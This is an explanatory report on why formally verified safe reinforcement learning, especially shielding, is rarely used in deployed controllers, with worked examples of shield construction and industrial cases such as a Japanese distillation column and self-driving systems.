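# Why formal safe reinforcement learning is not used in the field: infeasible, or not yet adopted?

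## What is being explained, and the competing explanations

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward later. Formal safe RL adds a mathematical proof that, under a stated model of the world, the controller will satisfy a given safety property, either always or with a given probability. The best-known technique is shielding, in which a separate component called a shield blocks or replaces unsafe actions before the equipment carries them out. The first work on shields for RL appeared in 2018, according to the review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

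Learned controllers already run real equipment. An RL algorithm has adjusted the valves of a distillation column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, for more than four years, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which the algorithm's supplier, Yokogawa, sponsored. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had officially adopted the algorithm after a field test of almost a year. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driverless car whose driving model learns partly through RL in simulation.

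The companies also describe what keeps these systems safe. The column's controller works within rule-based limits, backed up by alarms, interlocks (automatic devices that stop a process before it becomes dangerous) and human operators. Waymo checks each trajectory from the learned model in a separate onboard layer. The trucks in PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) have a similar layer that checks proposed trajectories for collisions. None of the companies mentions a formal safe RL proof in these accounts.

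The fact to be explained is that no well-known learned controller in service is publicly known to depend on such a proof for its safety. This doesn't establish that nobody uses the methods, because companies publish little about their safety engineering, and an unpublished proof may support one of these checks or some less visible system. Still, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) report in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that shielding has found few applications even in RL research. They develop a shielding tool, so they have little reason to understate shielding's success.

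Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, comes closest to an exception. It trains its driving policy by self-play among simulated road users, which Schwiger (2026) describes as a form of multi-agent RL in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*. Safety-critical control stays in a fast system "governed by formal safety layers" (Mobileye, *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026*, 2026). Mobileye calls its formal rules Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). One rule computes a minimum following distance from the speeds of two cars, the reaction time and the available braking. When the gap falls below that distance, the car brakes until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. *VLM-CASE* (2026) summarises a theorem that, under worst-case assumptions about response times and accelerations, a vehicle that makes the proper response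 never causes a collision.

Mobileye's theorem covers driving rules, but its account does not extend the proof to a shipped vehicle, with its cameras, software and brakes. The theorem also depends on fixed parameters, and *VLM-CASE* cites calibration studies in which no single set of parameters suited all conditions. The robotaxi business is not mature either, and Mobileye's own service is due to start in a US city in 2027 (Popa, 2026, *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027*). If the company published a proof for the whole system, the fact to be explained would need restating.

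### A vehicle that must stay in its lane

A toy example can introduce the vocabulary. A vehicle drives along a straight lane five cells wide, with the cells numbered −2 to 2 from left to right. At each time step, the controller steers one cell left, holds straight, or steers one cell right. A wind from the left then either does nothing or pushes the vehicle one cell to the right.

The vehicle's cell is the *state* and the steering choice is the *action*. The *policy* is the rule by which the trained controller picks an action in each state; in practice it is often a neural network. The *safety property* is that the vehicle never leaves cells −2 to 2. The *environment model* describes how the world responds to actions. Here it is a single line:

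next cell = y + a + w, with a ∈ {−1, 0, 1} and w ∈ {0, 1},

where y is the present cell, a the steering and w the wind.

A *formal guarantee* is a proof that the policy satisfies the safety property in this model. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) defines the general problem as finding an optimal policy π* such that π* ⊨ φ, where φ is the safety specification and ⊨ means "satisfies". The proof for the lane is short. The vehicle can leave the lane by steering right from cell 1 or 2, holding straight from cell 2, or steering left from cell −2. The other eleven combinations of cell and action keep it in the lane regardless of the wind. Every cell has at least one of these safe combinations, so a controller that starts in the lane and uses only them never leaves it.

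The safety guarantee depends on the model. If a real gust can push the vehicle two cells, a vehicle in cell 2 leaves the lane even while it steers left (2 − 1 + 2 = 3). The proof is still valid, but only for weaker wind. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) therefore requires a "conformant" model, one that covers all the safety-relevant behaviour of the real system. The model can be much simpler than the real system, as long as it errs on the side of caution.

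If strong gusts are rare and their probability is known, a weaker guarantee may still be possible, namely that the chance of leaving the lane within h steps is at most ε. The limit on the number of steps matters because an independent one-in-a-million chance of departure at each step gives about a 63% chance of at least one departure over a million steps.

### Why a test record or a penalty is something else

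Suppose the vehicle has completed n test trips without leaving its lane. If the trips are independent and future trips resemble them, a standard statistical bound puts the departure rate below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. Three million trips without a departure would support a claim of fewer than one departure per million trips. They would not show that departure is impossible, and they would provide little evidence about weather that did not occur during the tests.

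Waymo describes its safety as "proven, not just promised", but its evidence is statistical. It reports well over 100 million autonomous miles, with less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) also describes the company's case as a statistical comparison with human drivers. For some purposes, such a record can be better evidence than a proof, because it includes the real sensors and roads, whereas a proof covers only a model of them.

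Some methods combine testing with a mathematical guarantee. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) stress-tests a trained policy in simulation, then approves it, rejects it or falls back on a conventional controller. Its theorem guarantees at most a 10% probability of approving an unsafe policy, meaning one that fails in more than 5% of the specified scenarios. The guarantee applies to the selection procedure, not to what any one approved policy will do in a given state, so it falls outside formal safe RL as defined here.

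Penalties are weaker still. Suppose cutting close to the lane edge earns 2 extra points, leaving the lane loses 100, and the manoeuvre carries a 1% risk of leaving. The expected penalty is 1 point, so the policy that maximises reward takes the risk. A large enough penalty would make the best policy avoid the risk, but training only approximates that policy, and a trained network can behave badly in states it has not encountered. Krasowski and colleagues call such methods soft constraints and note that most safe RL research is of this type. A paper with "safe RL" in its title therefore often offers no safety guarantee. Soft constraints are attractive because they need no explicit environment model.

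The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) distinguishes statistical safety, where a controller stays within its limits on average, from hard safety, where it stays within them at every step. Process plants typically need hard safety both during and after training, but standard constrained RL mostly provides statistical safety, and only after training.

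### Three senses of "infeasible"

According to the infeasibility explanation, formal safe RL is unused because nobody can obtain its guarantees for real systems, or because doing so requires unacceptable trade-offs. This explanation combines three claims with very different prospects.

A guarantee may be *impossible in principle*. If wind can push the vehicle two cells at every step and steering recovers only one, no policy can keep it safe. Some general problems are also undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every instance. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists examples, some with controllers that see only part of the state and others with groups of independent agents. A particular machine may still be provably safe even when the general problem is undecidable, and researchers have built cautious shields for some partly observed systems. A missing model is harder to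 overcome. Krasowski and colleagues regard provably safe RL as inapplicable where nobody can write down a trustworthy description of the danger.

Or it may be *impossible at real size with known methods*. The lane has five states. A vehicle with ten safety-relevant quantities, each at a hundred levels, has 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, states. According to the same review, the best shielding methods handle environments with billions of states, around 10⁹, and engineers can narrow the gap by leaving out whatever does not affect safety. This explanation could stop being true as methods improve. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces the poor scaling of strict guarantees to linear programming, an optimisation technique that earlier methods relied on, and proposes a method that avoids it.

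Finally, a guarantee may be *possible but take too much work*. Much of that work is modeling. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes using RL to control the heating network of a research factory. Building and checking the simulation took substantial effort, manufacturers often withhold the details of their control logic, and every change to a plant can mean revising the model. Even after calibration against real data, the simulated energy totals over two days were off by 6% for electricity and 5% for gas. This simulation was built for training, and a proof would need a model with a defensible bound on such errors, which is harder to get than a good average fit.

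### Lag and substitution

According to the adoption-lag explanation, formal safe RL works but is not yet used because the necessary tools, skills, standards and incentives take years or decades to develop, as they did for the proofs of Airbus flight software and the seL4 operating-system kernel.

According to the substitution explanation, formal safe reinforcement learning goes unused because simpler safeguards already give users the safety they want. In the heating network, for example, the temperature in the buffer tank must stay between 45 and 85 °C in production mode. If it leaves that range, a rule-based controller takes over from the learned one until the temperature is back within it. This fallback only responds to breaches, whereas a proof would rule them out, but a brief breach may be tolerable in a tank of warm water.

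The lag explanation can be confused with the claim that proofs are too costly, because tools and skills affect cost. Let B be the value to a user of a proof beyond the safeguards already in place. Let C be what the proof costs today, and C* what it would cost once good tools, trained staff and accepted standards existed, with no further scientific advance. Users decline the proof whenever C exceeds B. Under the lag explanation, C* is below B, so waiting and ordinary investment will be enough to make the proof worth its cost. Under the infeasibility explanation, C* is above B even where B is large, and C* is effectively infinite where no proof is possible. Under the substitution explanation, B is small.

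The three explanations imply different responses if the limits, interlocks and fallbacks disappeared overnight. If substitution is the main reason formal methods are not used, users would start paying for proofs. If the main reason is lag, they would want to pay for proofs but would spend years hiring people and building tools first. If it is infeasibility, they would switch the learned controllers off.

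All three explanations can be partly true. At the same plant, proving that a valve command stays within its range may be trivial while proving a claim about product purity is infeasible. The causes also reinforce one another, because good interlocks leave few customers for proofs, which leaves little money for tools, and poor tools keep C high. How much each cause contributes, and in which industries, remains an open question.

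### What each explanation predicts

Under all three explanations, we would expect few or no proofs in use today, so finding few or none helps distinguish them only to the extent that some make this more likely than others. The explanations differ more sharply on four other points.

| Observation | Infeasibility | Adoption lag | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles developers report | Models they cannot build or trust; computations too large to finish; guarantees too cautious to be useful | Missing tools, scarce skills, no standard that accepts the proof | Little demand, because existing safeguards suffice |
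| Uptake in easy niches | Proofs enter service there and stop where systems grow larger or harder to model | Little at first, then growth from a few early users | Little wherever a simple fallback exists, more where none does |
| Better tools, same underlying methods | Little change beyond small systems | Uptake rises after a delay | Little change |
| Much cheaper proofs, model included | Uptake rises fairly soon | Uptake rises slowly, as standards and staff catch up | Little change, unless proofs undercut the existing safeguards |

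Pranger and Könighofer name the lack of software that connects shields to ordinary RL programs as the main obstacle, which counts as lag. They also name the effort of modelling, which could count as lag or infeasibility depending on how much of it training and tools can remove. Jang and colleagues complain that operators have no principled way to decide whether a policy is safe to deploy, which fits poorly with substitution but is consistent with either lag or infeasibility. These published reports are also a biased sample, because people who publish a tool tend to stress the obstacle it removes, and an engineer who decided that an interlock was enough has little reason to write a paper about it.

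An easy niche here is one with few safety-relevant quantities, well-understood physics, good sensors and serious harm if something goes wrong. The most informative niches also lack a simple safe state, as with a car at motorway speed, which cannot just switch off the way a heater can shut down or go back to its old controller. If proofs went unused for many years in easy niches without a simple safe state, that would be hard to explain by either infeasibility or substitution.

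Testing of the prediction about tools has only just begun. Pranger and Könighofer's library, TempestPy, lets users build a shield and attach it through Gymnasium, a standard programming interface for RL experiments. Previously, users had to extract the shield's lookup table and connect it by hand. The library includes models for small grid worlds, but users must still supply their own models for other environments. If adoption is only lagging, use should spread from those grid worlds to industrial problems over the following years. If the methods are infeasible, use should mostly stay in grid worlds.

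Another way to test the infeasibility explanation is to see whether use increases when proofs become easier to produce. It is a fair test only if both the computation and the validated model of the system become easier. If proofs needed almost no computation but a validated model of a chemical plant were as difficult to build as before, we should expect little change for chemical plants even if the infeasibility explanation is right.

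## Shielding: what the method needs and how far it has got

The list of permitted steering choices in the lane example was a small shield. With five cells and three actions, anyone can work it out by hand. For a larger system, a program has to derive the list from a model, and most of the trouble with shielding is getting a model that can be trusted and keeping it small enough to compute with.

### From a model to a list of permitted actions

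An engineer starts with an abstract model of the environment, which keeps only the features that matter for safety. For a delivery drone, these would include its position and the wind, but not the parcel's destination. The model is usually a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probability of every possible next state. The engineer also marks the states that count as violations, such as a collision.

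If the aim is absolute safety, the program ignores the probabilities and treats the environment as an opponent that always makes the worst possible move. It starts with the set of violating states and works backwards, adding every state from which the environment can force a move into the set whatever the controller does, until there are none left to add. From any state outside the final set, the controller can avoid a violation forever, and the shield permits exactly those actions that keep it outside. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the running time grows in proportion to the size of the model.

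Often no controller can achieve absolute safety. Sensors and motors occasionally fail, and if the model lets them fail at every step, the program may find no safe action at all. A probabilistic shield instead gives each action a risk. In the version that Pranger and Könighofer use, the risk of action a in state s is

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), summed over all next states s′,

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to s′, and V(s′) is the lowest probability of a later violation that any policy could achieve from there. For a state that is itself a violation, V is 1. The risk is therefore the chance of a violation if the controller takes this action now and acts as safely as possible from then on.

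The program computes V for short horizons first and works up to longer ones. With no steps left, V is 1 in the violating states and 0 everywhere else. With one step left, V in each state is the smallest risk among the available actions, calculated from the previous values. The same rule gives the values for two steps, three steps and so on. The horizon might be the length of a mission or the life of a battery.

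The user then sets a threshold, and the shield permits actions whose risk is at or below it. A *pre-shield* gives the controller a list of permitted actions to choose from. A *post-shield* lets the controller choose any action but replaces the choice if it is too risky, much as backup controllers do on aircraft. The replacement may be a fixed action such as braking. If every available action exceeds the threshold, Pranger and Könighofer's pre-shield permits only the least risky.

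The shield also needs the system's current state, so the user must supply a function that maps sensor readings to states of the abstract model. The proof doesn't cover the sensors. Even if the shield guarantees that a drone never enters a cell marked "building", the drone could still hit a building that its camera failed to recognise.

The user also cannot remove the shield once training is over, so the model, the translation function and the shield all have to run on the machine in service. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers for a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Shields improved performance during learning in every case. In most experiments, though, controllers trained with a shield behaved less safely without it than controllers that had never had one. A controller that never experiences a collision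 has little chance to learn to avoid collisions. The problem remained when shields gave the controller a negative reward for each blocked action.

### A worked example

Suppose a robot is approaching a corner and the threshold is 0.05. The action "turn" has two possible outcomes. With probability 0.99 the wheels grip and the robot reaches a state from which the lowest achievable probability of a later violation is 0.01. With probability 0.01 the wheels slip and it reaches a state where that probability is 0.5. The risk is

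0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0149,

so the shield permits the turn.

Now suppose the floor is more slippery than the engineer believed and the true probability of a slip is 0.2. The real risk is

0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.108,

more than twice the threshold. The shield still permits the turn, because it looks up the risk in a table that the program computed from the wrong number. As with the stronger gust in the lane example, the proof is still valid, but only for the floor in the model. The error would probably be larger still in practice, since the same wrong slip probability would also have gone into the values 0.01 and 0.5.

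However, the engineer only needs an upper bound on the slip probability. If that probability is q, the risk is 0.01 + 0.49q, which reaches 0.05 when q is about 0.082. Showing that the wheels slip less than 8% of the time is therefore enough to justify permitting the turn. For this reason, much of the recent work on shielding tries to bound probabilities rather than measure them precisely.

### What the threshold does not limit

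A threshold of 0.05 for each action can allow a risk much higher than 5% over the whole journey. Suppose that at every step the controller can take a shortcut with a 4% chance of a crash, and could then drive without risk. The shield permits the shortcut every time, because the formula calculates each risk as if the controller will drive safely afterwards, and ignores the risks already taken. A controller that takes the shortcut 20 times in a row has a 56% chance of crashing.

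*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges this problem and defends the choice. A shield that counted past risks would forbid actions because of dangers the controller had already survived. Such shields also tend to be conservative and hard to compute. But a user who wants to promise a customer or regulator that the chance of an accident is below 5% needs a limit that covers the whole journey.

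*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can always keep the total risk within a limit while leaving every safe policy alone. In the paper's counterexample, chance sends the system left or right with equal probability. On each side, the controller can choose between a safe action and one that certainly ends in a violation, and the total risk must not exceed 50%. A policy that takes the bad action on only one side is acceptable, but one that takes it on both sides always ends in a violation. When the system goes left, the shield has information only about what the controller does on the left. A shield that permits the bad action on both sides therefore allows the policy that always fails, while one that blocks it on either side interferes with an acceptable policy.

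Shield designers therefore have to compromise. Heck and colleagues' shield starts by permitting only the safest actions. It then adds permissions one at a time, based on what the controller has tried to do, and checks after each addition that the total risk stays within the limit. They compared it with a simpler shield that applies a threshold to each action separately. In a power-management task with a limit of 1%, the simpler shield permitted every action a reward-seeking controller chose, and the probability of a violation was 48%. The new shield kept that probability to 1% while permitting 79% of the controller's choices. In a drone-delivery task with a limit of 20%, the new shield permitted 66% of the choices, against 21% for a shield that permitted only the safest actions.

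The new shields were fast enough in these tests, answering at least 700 queries a second, and needed less than 500 megabytes of extra memory. But the tests assumed complete knowledge of the MDP, and the largest model had 87,000 states.

### How quickly the model grows

A real machine has continuous quantities such as speed, temperature and angle. The simplest way to fit them into a finite model is to divide each one into bins. With ten bins per variable, six variables give a million states and twelve give a trillion. Storing one eight-byte number for each state takes 8 megabytes with six variables and 8 terabytes with twelve, before counting the actions and the probabilities that connect the states.

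Ten bins is also crude. With a temperature range of 40 degrees, each bin would be four degrees wide, and the proof must assume the worst temperature in each bin to remain valid. Finer bins make the shield less cautious but the model larger.

Pranger and Könighofer's tool has this limit. They say it can handle only small state spaces because it stores every state separately. They plan to add symbolic methods, which represent large groups of states with compact formulas. Other researchers have tried to avoid the growth in four ways.

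**Abstraction** makes the shield's model smaller by leaving out details that don't affect safety. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses a small Pac-Man map with 28 free cells, each of which may or may not contain a coin. That allows 2²⁸, or about 268 million, arrangements of coins for every position of Pac-Man and the ghost. The coins affect the score but not whether the ghost catches Pac-Man, so the model can leave them out, which reduces it to 4,624 states.

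Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, applied the same idea to a much larger problem. Their full Pac-Man game has about 10⁵⁰ states, and the safety-relevant part has about 10¹². That part was still too large to analyse as a whole, so they checked it as many separate models of about a million states each. The 10¹² figure is therefore the size of a problem that could be split into pieces, not the size of a single model used to compute a shield. This is still the largest system in this report, and the review's statement that shields can handle billions of states cites a 2020 paper from the same line of work.

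Besides pruning, the Pac-Man result depends on a model of how the ghosts move. Jansen and colleagues observed the ghosts in small arenas and estimated the probability of each move from how often they made it. The shield's risk values are exact for this estimated model. Abstraction also requires someone to know which features are irrelevant to safety. This is obvious in Pac-Man, but in a chemical plant, a quantity that seems to affect only product quality may also affect pressure. If the abstraction merges states that differ in danger, the shield has to treat them all as dangerous, which can prevent the controller from exploring enough to learn a good policy.

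**Online computation.** A shield doesn't have to cover states that the system never visits, so Könighofer and colleagues (2022) compute risks during operation, and only for situations that could arise soon. Their example is a service robot in a corridor. It has no decision to make until it reaches the far end, so the program uses the travel time to analyse the choices available there, taking into account every position that other robots might have reached by then. They tested the method on two-player Snake, which has so many states that analysing them all in advance takes a lot of computation.

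The approach avoids the memory problem, but it must finish computing before the robot's next decision. Könighofer and colleagues give no upper limit on the computing time, so the robot may reach that decision before the result is ready. They recommend the method only where the system can wait, as a robot in a corridor can but a car on a motorway can't. If every state requires a decision, there is almost no time to compute between decisions, and the number of possible futures grows very quickly. The program also checks only a fixed number of steps ahead, so it may let the robot enter a situation in which every option is bad.

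**Reachability analysis** calculates a region that is certain to contain every state the system could reach next after a proposed action, instead of dividing space into bins. The action is safe if the whole region is safe and a safe action will exist everywhere in it. The region may be larger than necessary, which can make the shield reject a harmless action but never accept a harmful one. This method suits systems with continuous motion and bounded disturbances.

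Krasowski and colleagues tested methods of this kind on balancing a pendulum upright and on controlling a quadrotor in a vertical plane. They computed in advance a set of states in which the controller could always keep the system, so during operation the program only had to check that the next states stayed inside that set. All the methods they tested kept the systems safe. Simply replacing an unsafe action worked better on average, over five learning algorithms, than finding the nearest safe action or restricting the controller's choices beforehand. They warn that in complex scenarios with tight deadlines, a program may not have time to work out the full set of safe actions, in which case a prepared failsafe controller is the only practical replacement.

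**Parametric proofs.** Algebra can cover infinitely many states at once. Take a car approaching a stationary obstacle at distance d. Its speed is v, its greatest acceleration is A, its brakes guarantee a deceleration of b, and its controller makes a new decision every T seconds. The car may safely accelerate until the next decision if

vT + ½AT² + (v + AT)² / (2b) ≤ d.

The first two terms are the distance the car covers before the next decision, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop. At 20 metres per second, with A = 2, b = 6 and T = 0.1, the left side is about 36 metres. If the obstacle is 40 metres away, the shield permits acceleration. If it is 35 metres away, the shield makes the car brake, which takes 33 metres. The proof holds for every speed and distance, and the check is a line of arithmetic. As with Mobileye's following-distance rule, the guarantee depends on the parameters.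 If rain reduces the braking to 4 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 50 metres to stop and hits the obstacle in either case.

Könighofer and colleagues credit the first safe-learning work of this type to Fulton and co-workers, who used a theorem prover, a program that checks logical deductions, to verify models that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. A later version prepares several verified models in advance and selects among them as data arrive. A person had to choose the variables, which ruled out learning directly from camera images. Later researchers trained a detector to find the positions of dangerous objects in images and allowed for the detector's errors in the safety constraints. The amount of computation a parametric proof needs hardly depends on the number of states, but the proof requires someone to find a formula that describes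 the danger. That may be much harder for a distillation column or a crowded street than for a braking car.

The systems on which these groups tested their shields were small or very regular:

| Work | Test system | Model behind the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Jansen and colleagues | Pac-Man | About 10¹² states, in separate models of about 10⁶ |
| Heck and colleagues | Drone delivery on a grid | 87,000 states |
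| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | Grid world with bombs and medics | 4,950 states |
| Könighofer and colleagues | Two-player Snake | Built in parts during play |
| Krasowski and colleagues | Pendulum; quadrotor in a plane | Continuous, so no state count |

All of these are simulations, and there is no comparable record of sizes for physical machines. The review reports that shielding began with computer games and only recently reached robotics and autonomous driving, where it calls the work "first steps". Proofs for vehicles and robots also tend to establish a weaker property. Krasowski and colleagues write that researchers often settle for "legal" or "passive" safety, under which an unavoidable collision caused by someone else doesn't count as a violation.

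### Two diagnoses from 2026

The people who develop shields disagree about what limits their use. Pranger and Könighofer say the main obstacle is a lack of software, and they also cite a lack of expertise in formal methods. To their knowledge, their own program, Tempest, is the only available tool that computes shields for probabilistic environments. It is written in C++ and mostly runs from the command line, whereas most RL researchers work in Python. Users also had to write their models in PRISM, a specialist language that many of them don't know. TempestPy reduces the programming to a few lines, one each to name the model, state the property and set the threshold.

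The software exists, but it also needs a faithful model of the environment, and Pranger and Könighofer call building one a "formidable challenge". Their demonstrations avoid this challenge by using a companion library, MiniGridSafe, which generates the PRISM model automatically from the definition of a grid world, so the model and the environment agree by construction. In one of these worlds, the controller must cross slippery tiles next to lava. Shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 allowed few accidents during training, while a controller without a shield continued to fall in. The results show that the software works when the model is correct, but nobody can generate a model of a distillation column in this way, because no file defines the column.

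Hamel-De le Court and colleagues write that existing shields assume the user knows how the environment behaves, "a requirement that is seldom met in practice". Better software would not solve this problem. They therefore propose to learn the environment's probabilities from samples and to build a shield that allows for the uncertainty in those estimates.

The program tries every action in every state many times, counts the outcomes, and uses the counts to calculate an interval for each transition that very probably contains its true probability. The shield then uses the worst combination of probabilities that the intervals allow. It also sets a limit on the total risk and subtracts each action's risk from what remains, so its guarantee covers the whole run, which a threshold on each action would not do. If all the intervals contain the true values, every policy that the shield permits stays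 within the limit.

The turn at the corner shows how much data this takes. Suppose the robot slips once in 100 trials. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for the slip probability extends up to about 5.5%, which is below the critical 8.2%, so the shield could permit the turn. But the guarantee requires all the intervals to be correct. If the model contains 1,000 unknown probabilities and the user wants 95% confidence in the whole set, each interval can have at most a 0.005% chance of being wrong. The interval for the slip then extends to about 12.5%, the worst-case risk rises to 0.071, and the shield blocks a turn whose true risk may well be 0.015. With ten slips in 1,000 trials, the upper end falls to about 3% and the shield can permit the turn again.

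In the experiments, too, shields built from few samples were safe but earned low rewards. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, the intervals were at first so wide that the program could not construct a shield. With more samples, the rewards approached those of a shield that knew the true probabilities. A simpler shield without intervals, which treated the observed frequencies as exact, earned good rewards but often broke the safety limit when samples were few.

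The guarantee depends on two demanding assumptions. One concerns events that never occur in the samples. If the robot has not slipped in 20,000 trials, a slip may be impossible or merely rare, and the samples cannot show which. The user must therefore already know which transitions are possible, or know a lower bound on the probability of every possible transition. Suppose that bound is 1%, and the lower ends of the intervals for the observed outcomes add up to 99.5%. That leaves at most 0.5%, which is too little for any outcome the samples have missed. The rules of a game supply such a bound. For a machine, the faults that matter most are the rare ones, and it is hard to see where a bound on their probability would come from.

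The other assumption is access to a simulator that can be set to any state and can try any action there. The largest experiments used 20,000 samples per state and action. In a grid world with 225 states and five actions, that would be 22.5 million trials, which a simulator can run quickly. A physical machine that made one trial per second would need about 260 days, and it would have to enter the dangerous states deliberately and often. But if the samples come from a simulator, the intervals would contain the true probabilities for the simulated floor, and the real floor might be more slippery. For a physical machine, the method thus replaces the need for a correct model with the need for a correct simulator. That is still useful, since many companies have simulators and few have MDPs.

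The benchmarks were modest. Besides Pac-Man with one ghost, they included a grid world with bombs and a media player that must keep its buffer full without using the fast connection too often. Each had two variants, and the models used for the shields had between 225 and 4,950 states. In four of the six tasks, the shield only had to keep the probability of a violation below 50%. The strictest task required 99% compliance, but the researchers evaluated each controller on 15 episodes, too few to confirm that rate. The assurance in that task therefore depends more on the proof and its assumptions than on the test.

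Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, agree that typical RL applications come without a model, but they object to collecting the data first. They argue that this approach is hardly applicable in the real world because nothing protects the system while it gathers the samples. Their shield learns during training, starting with wide intervals and recomputing the permitted actions as data accumulate.

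This creates a dilemma at the start, when the shield has the least data. Suppose the data show only that an action's risk is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield blocks the action and may then never collect the data that would show it is safe. An optimistic shield permits it and may exceed the limit. Brorholt and colleagues test both kinds of shield, but no setting avoids the conflict, because the controller can learn about an unknown risk only by taking it or using outside knowledge. They also assume that the user knows every state and which transitions are possible. They consider this much more realistic than knowing the exact probabilities, and for many machines it probably is.

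Shielding can also work without a model, but the guarantee is weaker. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) trains a neural network to estimate the future cost of each action and bases the shield on that estimate. The paper proves an upper bound on the expected cost during training that depends only on the estimate's accuracy. The method needs no simulator and works with continuous quantities, so it avoids both the bins and the sampling. But users can calculate the bound only if they can say how far off the estimate may be. The bound also applies to the average cost over many runs, which can be acceptable even if a few runs are disastrous.

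The two diagnoses are compatible because they concern different researchers. Pranger and Könighofer describe what stops a researcher who has a model from using a shield, while Hamel-De le Court, Badings and their co-authors describe what stops someone who has none. The developers have also emphasised different obstacles depending on the remedy they were offering. Bettina Könighofer co-wrote both the 2022 work on online shielding, where the main obstacle is the computing effort of exhaustive analysis, and the 2026 work on TempestPy, where it is missing software. In between, she and Pranger helped write the review, which lists computing effort and dependence on a model among the drawbacks of shielding and raises the question of how anyone can obtain a reliable model of the world. The developers have come closest to removing the software obstacle. The need for a trustworthy model appears in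 all three accounts, and so far the experiments have met it by using games, grid worlds and simulators, whose rules someone had already written down.

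## Two learned controllers in industrial service: a distillation column and data-centre cooling

ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa built a simulator of ENEOS Materials' distillation column at Yokkaichi to train their learned controller. No ready-made file defining the column existed. The companies have described the project in enough detail that we can ask what a safety proof would have added.

The column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances with similar boiling points. Two valves are adjusted to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible, so that the column needs less steam. Rain, snow and changes in air temperature disturb the process. Conventional automatic control had not worked, and operators adjusted the valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global. ENEOS Materials chose this column because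 the company did not want to replace automatic controls that already worked.

### From the simulator to the valves

Yokogawa developed its algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The algorithm learned on a plant model that the team generated from design information (Yokogawa, 2022). About 30 learning trials were enough, according to *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, an article by a Yokogawa vice president in Chemical Processing.

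Engineers then checked the controller against past and live plant data, looking at whether it was stable, how it responded to problems, and whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. If its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear, they retrained it. For the next six months the controller only made recommendations, and operators typed in the ones they accepted. *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, 2021) describes the system in this advisory role. The controller's output had to stay within the range allowed by the equipment's safety specifications, and its developers tested it on a year of data from the real column.

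Direct control began on 17 January 2022 and lasted 35 days, against a target of 30, without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a plant employee recalls that operators phoned several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and ran for most of a year, through seasonal temperature changes of about 40°C. The companies report about 40% less steam than under manual control. According to a footnote in Yokogawa's 2023 announcement, the baseline is the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the figure does not describe the whole plant. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, reports no problems related to the model in more than four years of routine use.

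All these figures come from the two companies, and the four-year record comes from the 2026 article that Yokogawa sponsored. The safety record is harder for outsiders to judge than the steam savings, because they would probably hear about a leak or a fire but might never hear about a mistake that an interlock caught.

### What a proof would have added to the column

The plant has separate systems for emergency shutdown and fire, besides the rule-based limits, alarms and interlocks mentioned earlier. Operators can stop the AI and return to conventional operation, and the companies planned for malfunctions. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," Sakura told Control Global. One of FKDPP's inventors said in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022) that staff still watch the process from the control room, as they do with conventional controllers.

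The rule-based limits already guarantee that the commands stay within set bounds. A formal proof could also have covered the liquid level, which the controller aims to keep within 5% of its target. Suppose that disturbances can move the level by at most 0.5 percentage points a minute, and that the valves can move it by up to 1 point a minute in either direction. A shield could then permit any valve setting while the level is within 3.5 points of the target, since the level could move at most 1.5 points in the next minute, to the edge of the band. Beyond 3.5 points, the shield would make the valves push the level back at full rate, so it would return by at least half a point a minute.

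That proof takes a few lines, but the number 0.5 is made up. For the real column, someone would have to establish the largest combined effect of a cloudburst, a change in the feed and a drop in waste heat, and how long the level takes to respond to a valve. The simulator represented the column well enough for training, but the companies have published no bound on its errors. Weather was one of the reasons conventional control had struggled here, so a worst-case bound might be hard to find, or so cautious that the shield would interfere constantly.

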